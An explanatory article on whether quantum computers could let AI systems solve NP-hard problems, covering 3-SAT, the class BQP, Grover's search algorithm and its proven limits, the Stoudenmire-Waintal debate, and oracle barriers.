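# Whether quantum computing would let AI systems solve NP-hard problems

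## NP-hard problems and what a quantum computer does

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. Much of it concerns NP-hard problems, a large family that includes routing delivery vans, scheduling exams, packing containers and searching for short mathematical proofs. Nobody has found a method for any of them that stays fast on every input as the inputs get longer. A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. Popular articles often say that it would solve NP-hard problems quickly by examining every possible solution at once.

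*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) lists the design and training of future AI systems among the things that a practical method for solving NP-hard problems could transform. Such a method could also transform mathematical research. *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (Aaronson, 2008) pointed out that a machine able to solve these problems efficiently could take an open conjecture and search all possible proofs of up to a billion symbols. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has been correcting the popular account of quantum computing since the mid-2000s, did not think a quantum computer would be that machine. He expected it to be exceptionally fast at a few specific tasks and only modestly better than ordinary computers at most others.

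### 3-SAT, and what counts as hard

The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n variables, each of which is either true or false. Every condition names three variables and demands that at least one of them take a stated value. The question is whether some setting of the variables meets all the conditions together. Here is a case with three variables, x, y and z, and seven conditions:

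(x or y or z) and (x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z) and (not x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)

Three variables have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments of true or false. Each condition rules out exactly one of them. For instance, (x or y or z) fails only when all three variables are false. The seven conditions rule out seven different assignments and leave one, x true, y false, z true (101, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false), so the answer is yes. Adding the condition (not x or y or not z) rules out that assignment too, and the answer becomes no.

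Anyone can do this by hand for three variables. With n variables there are 2^n assignments. Each condition rules out an eighth of them, but the conditions overlap so much that counting them is no longer enough to tell whether any assignment satisfies them all. The obvious method is to try the assignments one by one. The table compares the number of trials this takes with a method that needs n^3 steps, and converts both into time on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

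| n | n^3 steps | Time | 2^n steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 0.000008 seconds | about 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.000125 seconds | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 seconds | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little with the methods on the right-hand side of the table. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle ten times as many variables with the n^3 method, but only ten more with the 2^n method.

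This is why complexity theorists call an algorithm "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size n. By this convention, an algorithm that took n^100 steps would count as efficient even though it would be useless, but in practice the powers tend to be small.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary, or classical, computer can solve efficiently. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a classical computer can check efficiently. *Quantum complexity*, a chapter of RWTH Aachen lecture notes, defines NP through a program that receives the input and a proposed proof. If the right answer is yes, at least one proof passes the program's check, and if it is no, none does. For 3-SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. For example, plugging 101 into the seven conditions above and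 checking each one confirms that they have a solution. The definition doesn't require a proof when the answer is no, and nobody knows how to give a short proof for every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula.

Any problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself doesn't need the proof. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal, and it has been open for 55 years. Basu and Sabin explain it with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

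An efficient method for 3-SAT would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, including Sudoku on grids of any size, because every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into 3-SAT. The translation starts from the procedure for checking a proof, which is a long series of small steps on bits. It produces a list of three-variable conditions that all hold exactly when each bit follows correctly from the bits before it and the check ends in acceptance. Some assignment therefore satisfies the list if and only if the original problem has a valid proof. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP, as 3-SAT is.

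Problems that ask for a best solution are often NP-hard without being in NP, since they are not yes-or-no questions. One example is the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the shortest network of lines connecting a set of points on a plane, with extra junctions allowed. According to computer science folklore, a soap film solves this problem by settling into the shortest network when two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped into soapy water. Aaronson reports trying this in his 2005 survey, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. With three or four pegs, the film usually found the shortest network. With more pegs it did so less reliably, the same arrangement could give different results on different dips, and sometimes the film failed to connect all the pegs. Almost any method can solve small cases of an NP-hard problem, so success on them is weak evidence about large ones.

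"Hard" here refers to the worst case, the most difficult input of a given size. Many large 3-SAT formulas are easy to solve. Aaronson notes that the usual heuristics, such as backtracking search and simulated annealing, solve some formulas quickly and get stuck on others. A program may therefore still do well on the inputs a shipping company has, even if the problem is NP-hard.

NP-hardness also does not specify how much time a problem requires. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps, but this is not a proven minimum. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. The new running time is not polynomial, and the speedup may never appear on real inputs. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm that month, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed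 refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

### Amplitudes, interference and measurement

Ordinary parallel computing does not overcome the growth of 2^n. Aaronson observes in his survey that one processor can do in time 10^20 × T whatever 10^20 processors can do in time T. Since 10^20 is close to 2^66, a speedup of that size lets exhaustive search handle about 66 more variables in the same time. When quantum computing emerged, researchers hoped it would provide a kind of parallelism that grows with the problem.

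The hope came from how many numbers it takes to describe a quantum computer. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has an amplitude for 0 and another for 1, each a number that can be positive, negative or complex. A set of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2^n n-digit strings of zeros and ones. The qubits are in a superposition when more than one amplitude is nonzero. A set of 300 qubits has about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

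Nobody can read that list, because measuring the qubits yields only one string. The chance of getting any particular string is the squared size of its amplitude. Measurement also ends the superposition and leaves the qubits holding the string that came out, so measuring them again gives the same string.

Amplitudes are useful because, unlike probabilities, they can have opposite signs and cancel, which physicists call interference. The Hadamard gate, the standard operation for creating superpositions, can show this with a single qubit. It turns 0 into a superposition with amplitude 1/√2 for both 0 and 1, and it turns 1 into a superposition with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Applying the gate once to a qubit that holds 0 and then measuring it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a coin toss. A second toss would leave a coin just as random, but applying the gate twice with no measurement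 in between returns the qubit to 0 with certainty. This happens because each final outcome can be reached by two routes. The routes to 1 contribute +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the routes to 0 contribute +1/2 and +1/2, which add up to 1.

A quantum computer can, in a sense, evaluate the seven-condition formula on all eight assignments at once. It starts with three qubits at 000 and applies a Hadamard gate to each, which gives all eight strings the amplitude 1/√8, or about 0.354. It then runs a circuit that evaluates the formula and writes the result into a fourth qubit, 1 for satisfied and 0 for not. Quantum operations act on every part of a superposition, so a single run of the circuit pairs 101 with 1 and each of the other seven assignments with 0.

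Measurement then returns each assignment with probability 0.354 squared, which is 1/8. Seven times out of eight, the result is an assignment that fails, with a 0 beside it, and everything the circuit computed about the other assignments is lost. Picking an assignment with three coin tosses and checking it on a classical computer has the same chance of success. With 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, that chance is 1 in 2^100. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, Aaronson also points out that looking at an equal superposition of all answers gives a random answer, which anyone could have picked without a quantum computer.

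A better circuit marks the satisfying assignment, 101, by changing its amplitude from +0.354 to −0.354, and leaves the other seven amplitudes at +0.354. Measuring at this stage would still be useless, because squaring the amplitudes removes the sign, but the sign can now affect interference. Without the sign change, applying the three Hadamard gates again would produce 000 with certainty, just as it produced 0 for the single qubit. With the sign change, the amplitude of 000 is (7 − 1)/8 = 3/4, and each of the other seven strings has an amplitude of 1/4 or −1/4. A measurement then gives 000 with probability 9/16 and each of the other strings, including 101, with probability 1/16, which is lower than the 1/8 chance of finding 101 by a blind guess.

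An unsatisfiable formula would always give 000, so any other reading shows that a solution exists. The probability of such a reading is 7/16, compared with 1/8 for guessing the solution at random. For a formula with n variables and one satisfying assignment, the probability is roughly 4/2^n. This is four times the probability of a correct guess, but at n = 100 both probabilities are negligible.

Interference helps only if the contributions to each wrong answer cancel while those to the right answer add up, and the designer of the algorithm has to arrange this without knowing which answer is right. The designer also cannot simply delete the wrong answers. Until someone measures the system, quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that every new amplitude is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones, and the squared sizes of the amplitudes must still add up to 1. Grover's search algorithm shifts amplitude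 towards the right answer within these rules, but only a little at a time, over about √(2^n) rounds.

The belief that a quantum computer works by trying every solution at once tends to persist even after it has been corrected. In Aaronson's parody of the typical press article, a quantum computer breaks "unbreakable" codes instantly because it tries all the keys at once. In *Speaking Truth to Parallelism at Cornell*, he recalls a listener who praised his talk and then asked whether quantum computers could solve NP problems in linear time by trying all the solutions at once, a question he had just spent half an hour answering. That same week, a reader sent him a draft article that promised exponential speedups for optimization, machine learning and "Big Data" on the same grounds.

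### BQP and its place among the classes

No single number describes how much faster a quantum computer is than a classical one, as Aaronson explains in Quanta Magazine. Any speedup is in how the running time grows with the length of the input. On small inputs the quantum computer may well be slower and more expensive, and it gains an advantage only as the inputs get longer. The natural comparison is therefore between classes of problems.

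BQP, short for bounded-error quantum polynomial time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently with a small chance of error. *Succinct Infinite-Horizon Lyapunov and LQR Value Problems Are BQP-Complete* (2026) gives the formal definition. For each input length, a classical program efficiently writes out a quantum circuit that uses polynomially many qubits and polynomially many gates from a fixed set. The circuit runs on the input, and measuring one designated qubit gives the answer. The qubit must come out as 1 with probability at least 2/3 if the right answer is yes, and at most 1/3 if it is no. The exact fractions are not important, because running the circuit a thousand times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to below one in a trillion trillion.

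The definition of BQP assumes gates that work as intended. Real qubits suffer from decoherence, unwanted interaction with their surroundings that acts like a premature measurement. Quantum error correction, the known remedy, spreads each qubit of the computation over dozens or even thousands of physical ones. Even perfect error correction would not let a quantum computer solve a problem outside BQP efficiently, so engineering progress alone would not be enough.

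P lies inside BQP because quantum gates can simulate classical ones. BQP lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This is because the amplitude of a final outcome is a sum over all the routes by which the gates could have led to it. There are exponentially many routes, but a classical computer can calculate one route's contribution, add it to a running total, and reuse the same memory for the next. A classical computer with enough time can therefore solve every problem that a quantum computer can, so the only advantage a quantum computer can offer is speed.

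No one has fully proved that this speedup exists. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) points out that a proof of P ≠ BQP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, because BQP contains P and is contained in PSPACE. The case for such speedups rests on particular problems for which people have found an efficient quantum algorithm but no efficient classical one. The most famous example is Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring whole numbers. It works because factoring has a hidden period, a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, and interference cancels the outcomes that do not fit it. Computer scientists do not believe that factoring is NP-complete, so an efficient way to factor gives no efficient way to solve 3-SAT.

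It is not known whether NP is contained in BQP. Nobody has found an efficient quantum algorithm for 3-SAT or any other NP-complete problem, and nobody has proved that none exists. *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem* (2025) includes "NP is not contained in BQP" in its diagram of the classes, labeled as a belief rather than a theorem. According to *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026), part of the reason for this belief is that NP-complete problems seem to lack the structure that an exponential quantum speedup requires.

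Proving the belief, that some problem in NP lies outside BQP, would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, every problem in NP would lie in P and hence in BQP, so a proof of the belief would also establish P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. In response, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had earlier lowered it from 97%. A day later, Basu and Sabin report, he wrote that he felt a proof was "not far".

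A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, because P ≠ NP is a statement about classical computers. In his 2007 post *A complexity theorist's (non)apology*, Aaronson admitted that complexity theorists had no idea how to get from classical hardness to quantum hardness. He was defending himself and his former adviser, Umesh Vazirani. Both had written to the press to dispute the claim that quantum computers solve NP-complete problems in one shot, and several physicists complained that they were presenting a conjecture as fact. Aaronson replied that he had called the hardness of these problems for quantum computers "accepted", not "proved". He added that Vazirani's letter concerned methods that explore all the solutions in parallel without using the structure of the problem, and that a theorem shows those methods can't solve the problems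 efficiently.

A reader raised a better objection in the comments, arguing that the evidence that NP lies outside BQP looked much weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP, partly because people had spent far less time looking for quantum algorithms. Another commenter, who would have been shocked to see NP inside BQP, agreed and compared the evidence to hundreds of tons for P ≠ NP and one ton for NP lying outside BQP. Aaronson promised to eat a crow if anyone proved that BQP contains NP. Almost two more decades of research have not produced an efficient quantum algorithm for any NP-complete problem. That weakens the objection somewhat, but the evidence for P ≠ NP is still stronger, so it remains the safer bet.

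## Searching without structure: Grover's algorithm and its limit

In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that finds a satisfying assignment among N candidates in about √N steps. It uses the formula only to check candidates. Computer scientists call a function that an algorithm can evaluate but not inspect an oracle, or black box, and they call each evaluation a query. A classical computer searching a black box for a single satisfying assignment has to try candidates one by one, which takes N/2 queries on average. A formula with n variables has N = 2^n candidates, so Grover's algorithm reduces the number of queries from about 2^n to about 2^(n/2). This square-root reduction is called a quadratic speedup.

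### One round in numbers

The algorithm starts from the equal superposition in the seven-condition example, where each of the eight strings has an amplitude of 0.354. It then repeats a round of two steps, a sign flip and a reflection. As before, the sign flip uses one query to make the amplitude of the satisfying assignment, 101, negative. The reflection replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the mean of all eight amplitudes, so an amplitude far below the mean ends up equally far above it.

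After the first sign flip, the mean amplitude is (7 × 0.354 − 0.354)/8 = 0.265. The reflection changes the amplitude of 101 to 2 × 0.265 + 0.354 = 0.884 and that of each other string to 2 × 0.265 − 0.354 = 0.177. Squaring 0.884 gives a 78% chance of measuring 101, compared with 12.5% for a blind guess. In the second round, the flip changes the amplitude of 101 to −0.884, and the mean drops to 0.044. The reflection then changes the amplitude of 101 to 0.972, which raises the chance of measuring it to 94.5%.

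The computer has to carry out the reflection without reading any of the amplitudes. Zalka, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, breaks the reflection into three operations: a Hadamard gate on every qubit, a sign change on every string except 000, and the Hadamard gates again. The first set of Hadamard gates makes the amplitude of 000 equal to √8 times the mean, which in the example is √8 × 0.265, or 3/4. The other seven amplitudes then depend only on the deviations from the mean, so changing their signs reverses the deviations. The last set of gates converts the result back into amplitudes for the original strings. None of these operations depends on which string satisfies the formula.

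More rounds do not always help:

| Rounds | Amplitude of 101 | Amplitude of each other string | Chance of measuring 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33.0% |
| 4 | −0.110 | −0.376 | 1.2% |

After two rounds the other seven amplitudes are slightly negative. The next sign flip makes the amplitude of 101 negative too, so the mean falls below zero and the reflection lowers 101's amplitude instead of raising it. By the fourth round, a blind guess would be ten times as likely to find 101 as a measurement. The measurement's chance of success then rises again and passes 99.9% at the sixth round.

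### Why the count is about (π/4)√N

The rise and fall come from a rotation. All the strings that fail the formula share the same amplitude throughout, so two numbers describe the whole state: the amplitude of the satisfying assignment and the combined amplitude of the other strings. Their squares add up to 1, so the state is a point on a circle of radius 1. The point's height is the amplitude of the satisfying assignment. The starting state sits at a small angle θ above the horizontal axis, where sin θ = 1/√N.

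The sign flip mirrors the point in the horizontal axis, which takes an angle φ to −φ. The reflection about the mean then mirrors it in the line through the starting state, which takes −φ to φ + 2θ. Each round therefore turns the state by 2θ. After j rounds the angle is (2j + 1)θ and the chance of success is sin²((2j + 1)θ). Boyer, Brassard and colleagues derived this formula in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (1996), soon after Grover's discovery. With eight strings, θ is 20.7°, so the state moves from 20.7° to 62.1° and then to 103.5°, slightly past the top of the circle at 90°.

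The best time to stop is when (2j + 1)θ is closest to 90°, or π/2 in radians. Setting the two equal gives j = π/(4θ) − 1/2. When N is large, θ is very close to 1/√N, so the number of rounds is about (π/4)√N. Boyer and colleagues show that the chance of failure can be kept to at most 1/N even after rounding j to a whole number.

The square root arises because a probability is the square of an amplitude. Each early round adds about 2/√N to the amplitude of the satisfying assignment. After k such rounds, the amplitude is about 2k/√N and the chance of success is about 4k²/N. A classical search that has tried k candidates has only a k/N chance of success.

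With 20 variables there are about a million candidates. If only one is a solution, 804 rounds will almost certainly find it, but twice as many rounds would almost certainly fail. Stopping after 596 rounds gives the shortest average time. The chance of success is then about 84%, and starting over after each failure brings the average to 706 rounds.

All this assumes exactly one solution. With t solutions, the first angle is larger and the right number of rounds is about (π/4)√(N/t), so the user needs to know t to know when to stop. If the million candidates included four solutions instead of one, 804 rounds would turn the state through almost exactly half a circle and find a solution less than once in a million runs. Boyer and colleagues solved this by choosing the number of rounds at random from a range that grows by a fifth after each failure. When solutions are rare, the expected total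 number of rounds is less than four times what it would be if t were known. Ronald de Wolf adds in his lecture notes, *Quantum Computing* (2019), that when t is known exactly, a small adjustment removes the remaining chance of failure. If the formula has no solution, every assignment the search returns fails the check, and after a number of rounds proportional to √N the user can conclude, with a small chance of error, that none exists.

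### Why no quantum algorithm can do better

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that every quantum algorithm for searching a black box needs a number of queries at least proportional to √N, so none can use far fewer than Grover's. This theorem is the basis for Umesh Vazirani's letter to the press. Aaronson calls it the BBBV theorem, after its four authors. Zalka's version of the proof is short enough to outline here.

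Any quantum algorithm that makes T queries, with any operations between them, can be run on an empty box, which marks nothing, or on a box that marks one item, y. Both runs start in the same state, but they must end in clearly different states for the algorithm to tell the boxes apart. The distance between two states is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their amplitudes.

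Only queries can increase this distance, because the operations between queries are the same in both runs and quantum operations preserve distances. (Zalka notes that any measurements made along the way can be postponed to the end without extra queries.) A query acts differently in the two runs only on the part of the superposition that queries y. If that part has amplitude a, flipping its sign moves the state by 2a. The final distance is therefore at most twice the sum, over all T queries, of the amplitude on y when the algorithm runs on the empty box.

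At each query, the squared amplitudes on all N items add up to at most 1, so over T queries they add up to at most T. If the algorithm spreads its amplitude evenly, every item gets an amplitude of 1/√N at each query, and T queries separate the two runs by at most 2T/√N. With 100 variables, one query separates them by less than two parts in a thousand trillion. An algorithm that favors some items does worse on the others, and it has to succeed wherever the marked item is. Summed over every possible marked item y, the squared distances between the runs come to at most 4T², so their average is at most 4T²/N.

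In the last step, RWTH Aachen's lecture notes use the fact that the probabilities of a "yes" in the two runs can't differ by more than the distance between the final states. If the algorithm must answer "yes" with probability at least 2/3 when there is a marked item and at most 1/3 when there is none, the average squared distance must be at least 1/9, so 4T²/N ≥ 1/9 and T ≥ √N/6. For 100 variables, that is about 190 trillion queries. Grover's algorithm uses about 880 trillion and finds the item with near certainty.

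The gap between those two figures comes partly from the weaker success requirement and partly from loose steps in the argument. Zalka tightened those steps and showed that, for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm has the highest chance of finding the marked item that quantum mechanics allows.

The theorem does not prove that NP lies outside BQP, because it applies only to black-box search, and an algorithm for 3-SAT can analyze the formula's conditions.

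### Running times for 100 and 200 variables

The time needed for (π/4)√N rounds depends on the speed of each round, so the table uses two speeds. The first is a billion rounds a second, to match the billion trials a second allowed for exhaustive search. The second is based on *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm* (Stoudenmire and Waintal, 2023), which estimates that a round on n variables takes at least 60n elementary gates and assumes a very fast 10 nanoseconds per gate. The calculation here assumes that the gates run one after another.

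| n | Grover rounds | Time at a billion rounds a second | Time with 10-nanosecond gates | Exhaustive search at a billion trials a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 × 10^14 | 10 days | 1,700 years | 40 trillion years |
| 200 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 32 trillion years | 4 × 10^18 years | 5 × 10^43 years |

A quadratic speedup doubles the number of variables that exhaustive search can handle in a given time. At equal speeds, a quantum computer searches 200 variables in about the time a classical computer needs for 100. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

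Assuming equal speeds also favors the quantum computer. A round for 100 variables takes at least 6,000 or so gates, which is why the 10 days turn into 1,700 years. Classical computers can also run many more than a billion trials a second. Stoudenmire and Waintal calculate that a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second could settle any 70-variable problem in a day by brute force. At that rate, 100 variables would take it about 3 million years, so the quantum computer would still finish first, though both would take too long to be practical.

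The gates would also have to be almost perfect. A single run on 80 variables uses several thousand trillion gates, so an even chance of success requires an error rate of at most about 2 in 10^16 per gate. Only error correction could plausibly achieve that, and it would lengthen all the quantum times in the table.

### More machines

Dividing a classical search among k computers makes it k times faster, but dividing Grover's search among k quantum computers makes it only √k times faster. Each quantum computer has N/k candidates to search, which takes about (π/4)√(N/k) rounds. A million quantum computers would therefore search a thousand times as fast as one.

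The cause is again the squaring of amplitudes. The chance of success grows with the square of the number of rounds, so one long run is more likely to succeed than many short ones with the same total number of rounds. Splitting the search among k machines loses part of that benefit, and together they make √k times as many queries as a single machine would.

Zalka also proved that no better way of sharing the work exists, even if the machines are linked into a single quantum computer that queries k copies of the box at once. In the proof above, k simultaneous queries raise the total of the squared amplitudes at each step from 1 to k. The average squared distance after T steps is then at most 4kT²/N, so T can shrink only by a factor of √k if that bound is to stay the same. Finishing the 200-variable search in one year at a billion rounds a second would take about 10^27 quantum computers.

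Parallel hardware therefore reduces the quantum advantage. One quantum computer needs roughly √N times fewer steps than one classical computer. With k machines on each side, that factor falls to roughly √(N/k).

### Does the speedup survive when the box is open?

The physicists Miles Stoudenmire and Xavier Waintal originally posted their paper in March 2023 under a bolder title, *Grover's Algorithm Offers No Quantum Advantage*. They objected that nobody runs Grover's algorithm on a real black box, though they did not dispute the theorems about black boxes. Somebody has to program the circuit that evaluates the formula, and they can give that circuit to a classical computer too. Stoudenmire and Waintal argued that a fair comparison gives both computers the same circuit.

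They then described a way for a classical computer to use the circuit. One version simulates the circuit on the equal superposition and calculates a single amplitude, which equals the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. In the seven-condition example this is 1/8. The next simulation fixes z at 0. The amplitude is now zero, so z must be 1. With z = 1 and y fixed at 0, the amplitude is not zero, so y can stay at 0. Fixing x at 0 as well gives zero again, so x must be 1, and the solution is 101. The method needs about n simulations of the circuit, while Grover's algorithm has to run it about √(2^n) times. A quantum computer can't use this method, because measuring a superposition doesn't reveal its amplitudes.

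Everything then depends on how long one simulation takes. Stoudenmire and Waintal pointed out that between rounds of Grover's algorithm the qubits have very little entanglement, the quantum correlation that usually makes many-qubit states hard to simulate. Entanglement builds up only while the circuit evaluates the formula, and for some formulas it stays low even then. Their program solved 60-variable 3-SAT formulas with an almost one-dimensional structure in just under two seconds. They concluded that Grover's algorithm has no "generic" advantage, and that anyone who claims an advantage for a particular problem must first show that the circuit is hard to simulate.

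Aaronson replied within days in *Of course Grover's algorithm offers a quantum advantage!*, calling the paper "a mishmash of the well-known and the mistaken". According to the paper's original abstract, the classical method performed Grover's task with a linear number of calls to the oracle. Aaronson wrote that any classical search of a black box provably needs about 2^n queries, so the method must not be treating the circuit as a black box. He would rather say that it makes no queries at all, because it works outside the setting of Grover's algorithm. When he and his colleagues use the word "generic", they mean that Grover's algorithm has a quadratic advantage on the black-box problem, not that it beats the best classical method tailored to each particular function, which would be "trivially false".

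Waintal wrote back that complexity theorists never question their hypotheses. In *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, Aaronson answered with his 2017 undergraduate lecture notes, where he had already written that the speedup is proven for black boxes but only conjectured for explicit circuits. The conjecture's plausibility depends on the problem. For 3-SAT, the notes gave a classical running time of about 1.3^n, which beats the roughly 1.41^n of a plain Grover search. The best case for Grover's algorithm is CircuitSAT, which asks whether any input makes a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates output 1. No one had found a classical method for CircuitSAT even slightly better than brute force.

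The simulation method does not threaten that case. Alex Meiburg, a student who had discussed the paper with Aaronson, argued in the comments that circuits for hard problems generally produce a lot of entanglement, while those with little entanglement tend to come from problems that are already easy for classical methods. By Stoudenmire and Waintal's own argument, P would equal NP if the circuits for an NP-complete problem were always easy to simulate. In the 2024 version of their paper, they say that CircuitSAT probably takes about 2^n steps in the worst case, even with their method, and that an ideal quantum computer would still have an advantage on some problems.

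By then little of the theoretical dispute was left. Waintal had sent Aaronson a list of points on which he thought everyone agreed, including the black-box speedup and CircuitSAT as a candidate for a real speedup, and he suspected that the rest was "purely a semantic issue". The two sides had always largely agreed on the practical difficulties, and Aaronson's response to the warnings about noise and the overhead of error correction was "no duh". Aaronson was right about the theorem, and the original title was wrong. But anyone who wants to use Grover's algorithm on an actual problem still has to answer Stoudenmire and Waintal's question about the best classical competitor.

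One of the arguments from 2023 relied on a conjecture that has since been refuted. De Wolf had commented that Grover's algorithm solves general satisfiability problems in about 2^(n/2) steps, and that if this were no speedup over classical algorithms, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis would be false. That conjecture says, roughly, that the best classical running time gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as the conditions in a formula are allowed to include more variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes subexponential time whenever the number of variables per condition has a fixed limit, which refutes both this conjecture and the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis.

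This removes a reason to believe in the speedup but doesn't show that the speedup is absent. CircuitSAT can be translated into 3-SAT, but the standard translation adds a variable for every gate. A circuit with n inputs and n² gates becomes a formula with more than n² variables, and a running time that is subexponential in n² can still be far larger than 2^n. This translation therefore lets the new algorithm overtake a plain Grover search on circuits whose number of gates is proportional to n, but not on much larger ones. Even on the smaller circuits, the algorithm makes no difference at 100 or 200 variables, because Szeider calculated its threshold, for OpenAI's version, as 2^131071 variables and clauses.

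## What oracle results show about NP and BQP

The usual argument that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently has two premises:

1. Black-box search over 2^n candidates takes about 2^(n/2) quantum queries.
2. NP-complete problems offer no structure that would let a quantum computer do much better than black-box search.

If both claims are true, NP is not inside BQP. Bennett and colleagues proved the bound on black-box search, but nobody has proved the claim about structure, so the conclusion is only as certain as that claim. Because 3-SAT does have structure that classical algorithms exploit, the claim should be only that no such structure brings the quantum running time down to a polynomial.

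### What Bennett and colleagues proved

Complexity theorists state results of this kind in terms of oracle worlds. They pick an oracle, let every classical and quantum program query it, and compare the resulting complexity classes. A statement that is true in the world of an oracle A holds "relative to A".

Bennett and colleagues used a random oracle, a function that sends each string of n bits to a random string of n bits. The problem is to decide whether the function sends any x to a given string y. This problem is in NP relative to the oracle, because anyone who has such an x can confirm it with one query. They proved that, with probability 1 over the choice of oracle, no quantum algorithm solves every problem in NP relative to the oracle in time that grows more slowly than 2^(n/2).

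"Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing" also proves that, with a random permutation as the oracle, a quantum computer needs on the order of 2^(n/3) steps to solve some problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs. Factoring, phrased as a yes-or-no question, is also a problem of this kind, and Shor's algorithm solves it efficiently. This does not contradict the bound, because the bound comes from counting queries to the oracle, and factoring involves no oracle.

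In *Doing my oracle duty*, a 2010 exchange with readers, Aaronson offered a test of whether someone understands what an oracle is. Suppose an oracle is designed to hide a secret string, answering 1 on that string and 0 on all others. Even if P equaled NP in the real world, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would not help anyone find the string. Using the algorithm would require writing the oracle as a formula, and a program that can only send inputs and read outputs cannot do that.

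### Why no oracle can settle the question

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that P equals NP relative to some oracles and differs from NP relative to others. The two classes are equal relative to an oracle that solves a PSPACE-complete problem, one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Polynomial memory is enough to simulate any NP computation, including its queries to this oracle, so a polynomial-time program can pass the whole question to the oracle and return its answer. The same reasoning applies to quantum computations, so P, NP and BQP are all equal relative to this oracle. BQP therefore contains NP relative to this oracle, but it does not contain NP relative to a random oracle.

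Many proof techniques relativize, meaning that they work in every oracle world. For example, a proof in which one program simulates another step by step still works if both programs can query an oracle. No relativizing proof can show that NP lies outside BQP, because it would also apply relative to the PSPACE-complete oracle, where the claim is false. Nor can one show that NP lies inside BQP, because that claim is false relative to a random oracle. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) gives the classical version of this argument, about P versus NP, as an example of a formal barrier. A proof that settles whether BQP contains NP must use some feature of real computation that is missing when part of the computation is a black box.

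Such proofs exist, and the best-known one shows that IP equals PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which an efficient classical checker, who may toss coins, can question an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover and become convinced that the answer is yes. The proof translates a computation into polynomials and tests them at random points, which is impossible for steps inside a black box. IP and PSPACE differ relative to almost every oracle, so anyone who had treated random oracles as a guide to the real world would have reached the wrong conclusion. Aaronson compares this to the real numbers, almost all of which are uncomputable, although the ones people care about, such as π and √2, keep turning out to be computable.

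In 2026 Adam Bouland, Andrew Huang and colleagues built an oracle relative to which BQP is not inside IP, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. Without the oracle, BQP is inside IP, because PSPACE contains BQP and IP equals PSPACE.

Oracle results still have value despite these examples. Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer (2021) note in *The Acrobatics of BQP* that almost all the known failures come from the algebraic techniques of interactive proofs. Oracle results have also led to real algorithms. Shor arrived at his factoring algorithm by replacing the oracle in Daniel Simon's earlier black-box problem with a concrete function. The theorem of Bennett and colleagues is similarly useful because it shows that anyone seeking a method much faster than Grover's should look to the details of a particular NP-complete problem.

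### Quantum computers outside the polynomial hierarchy

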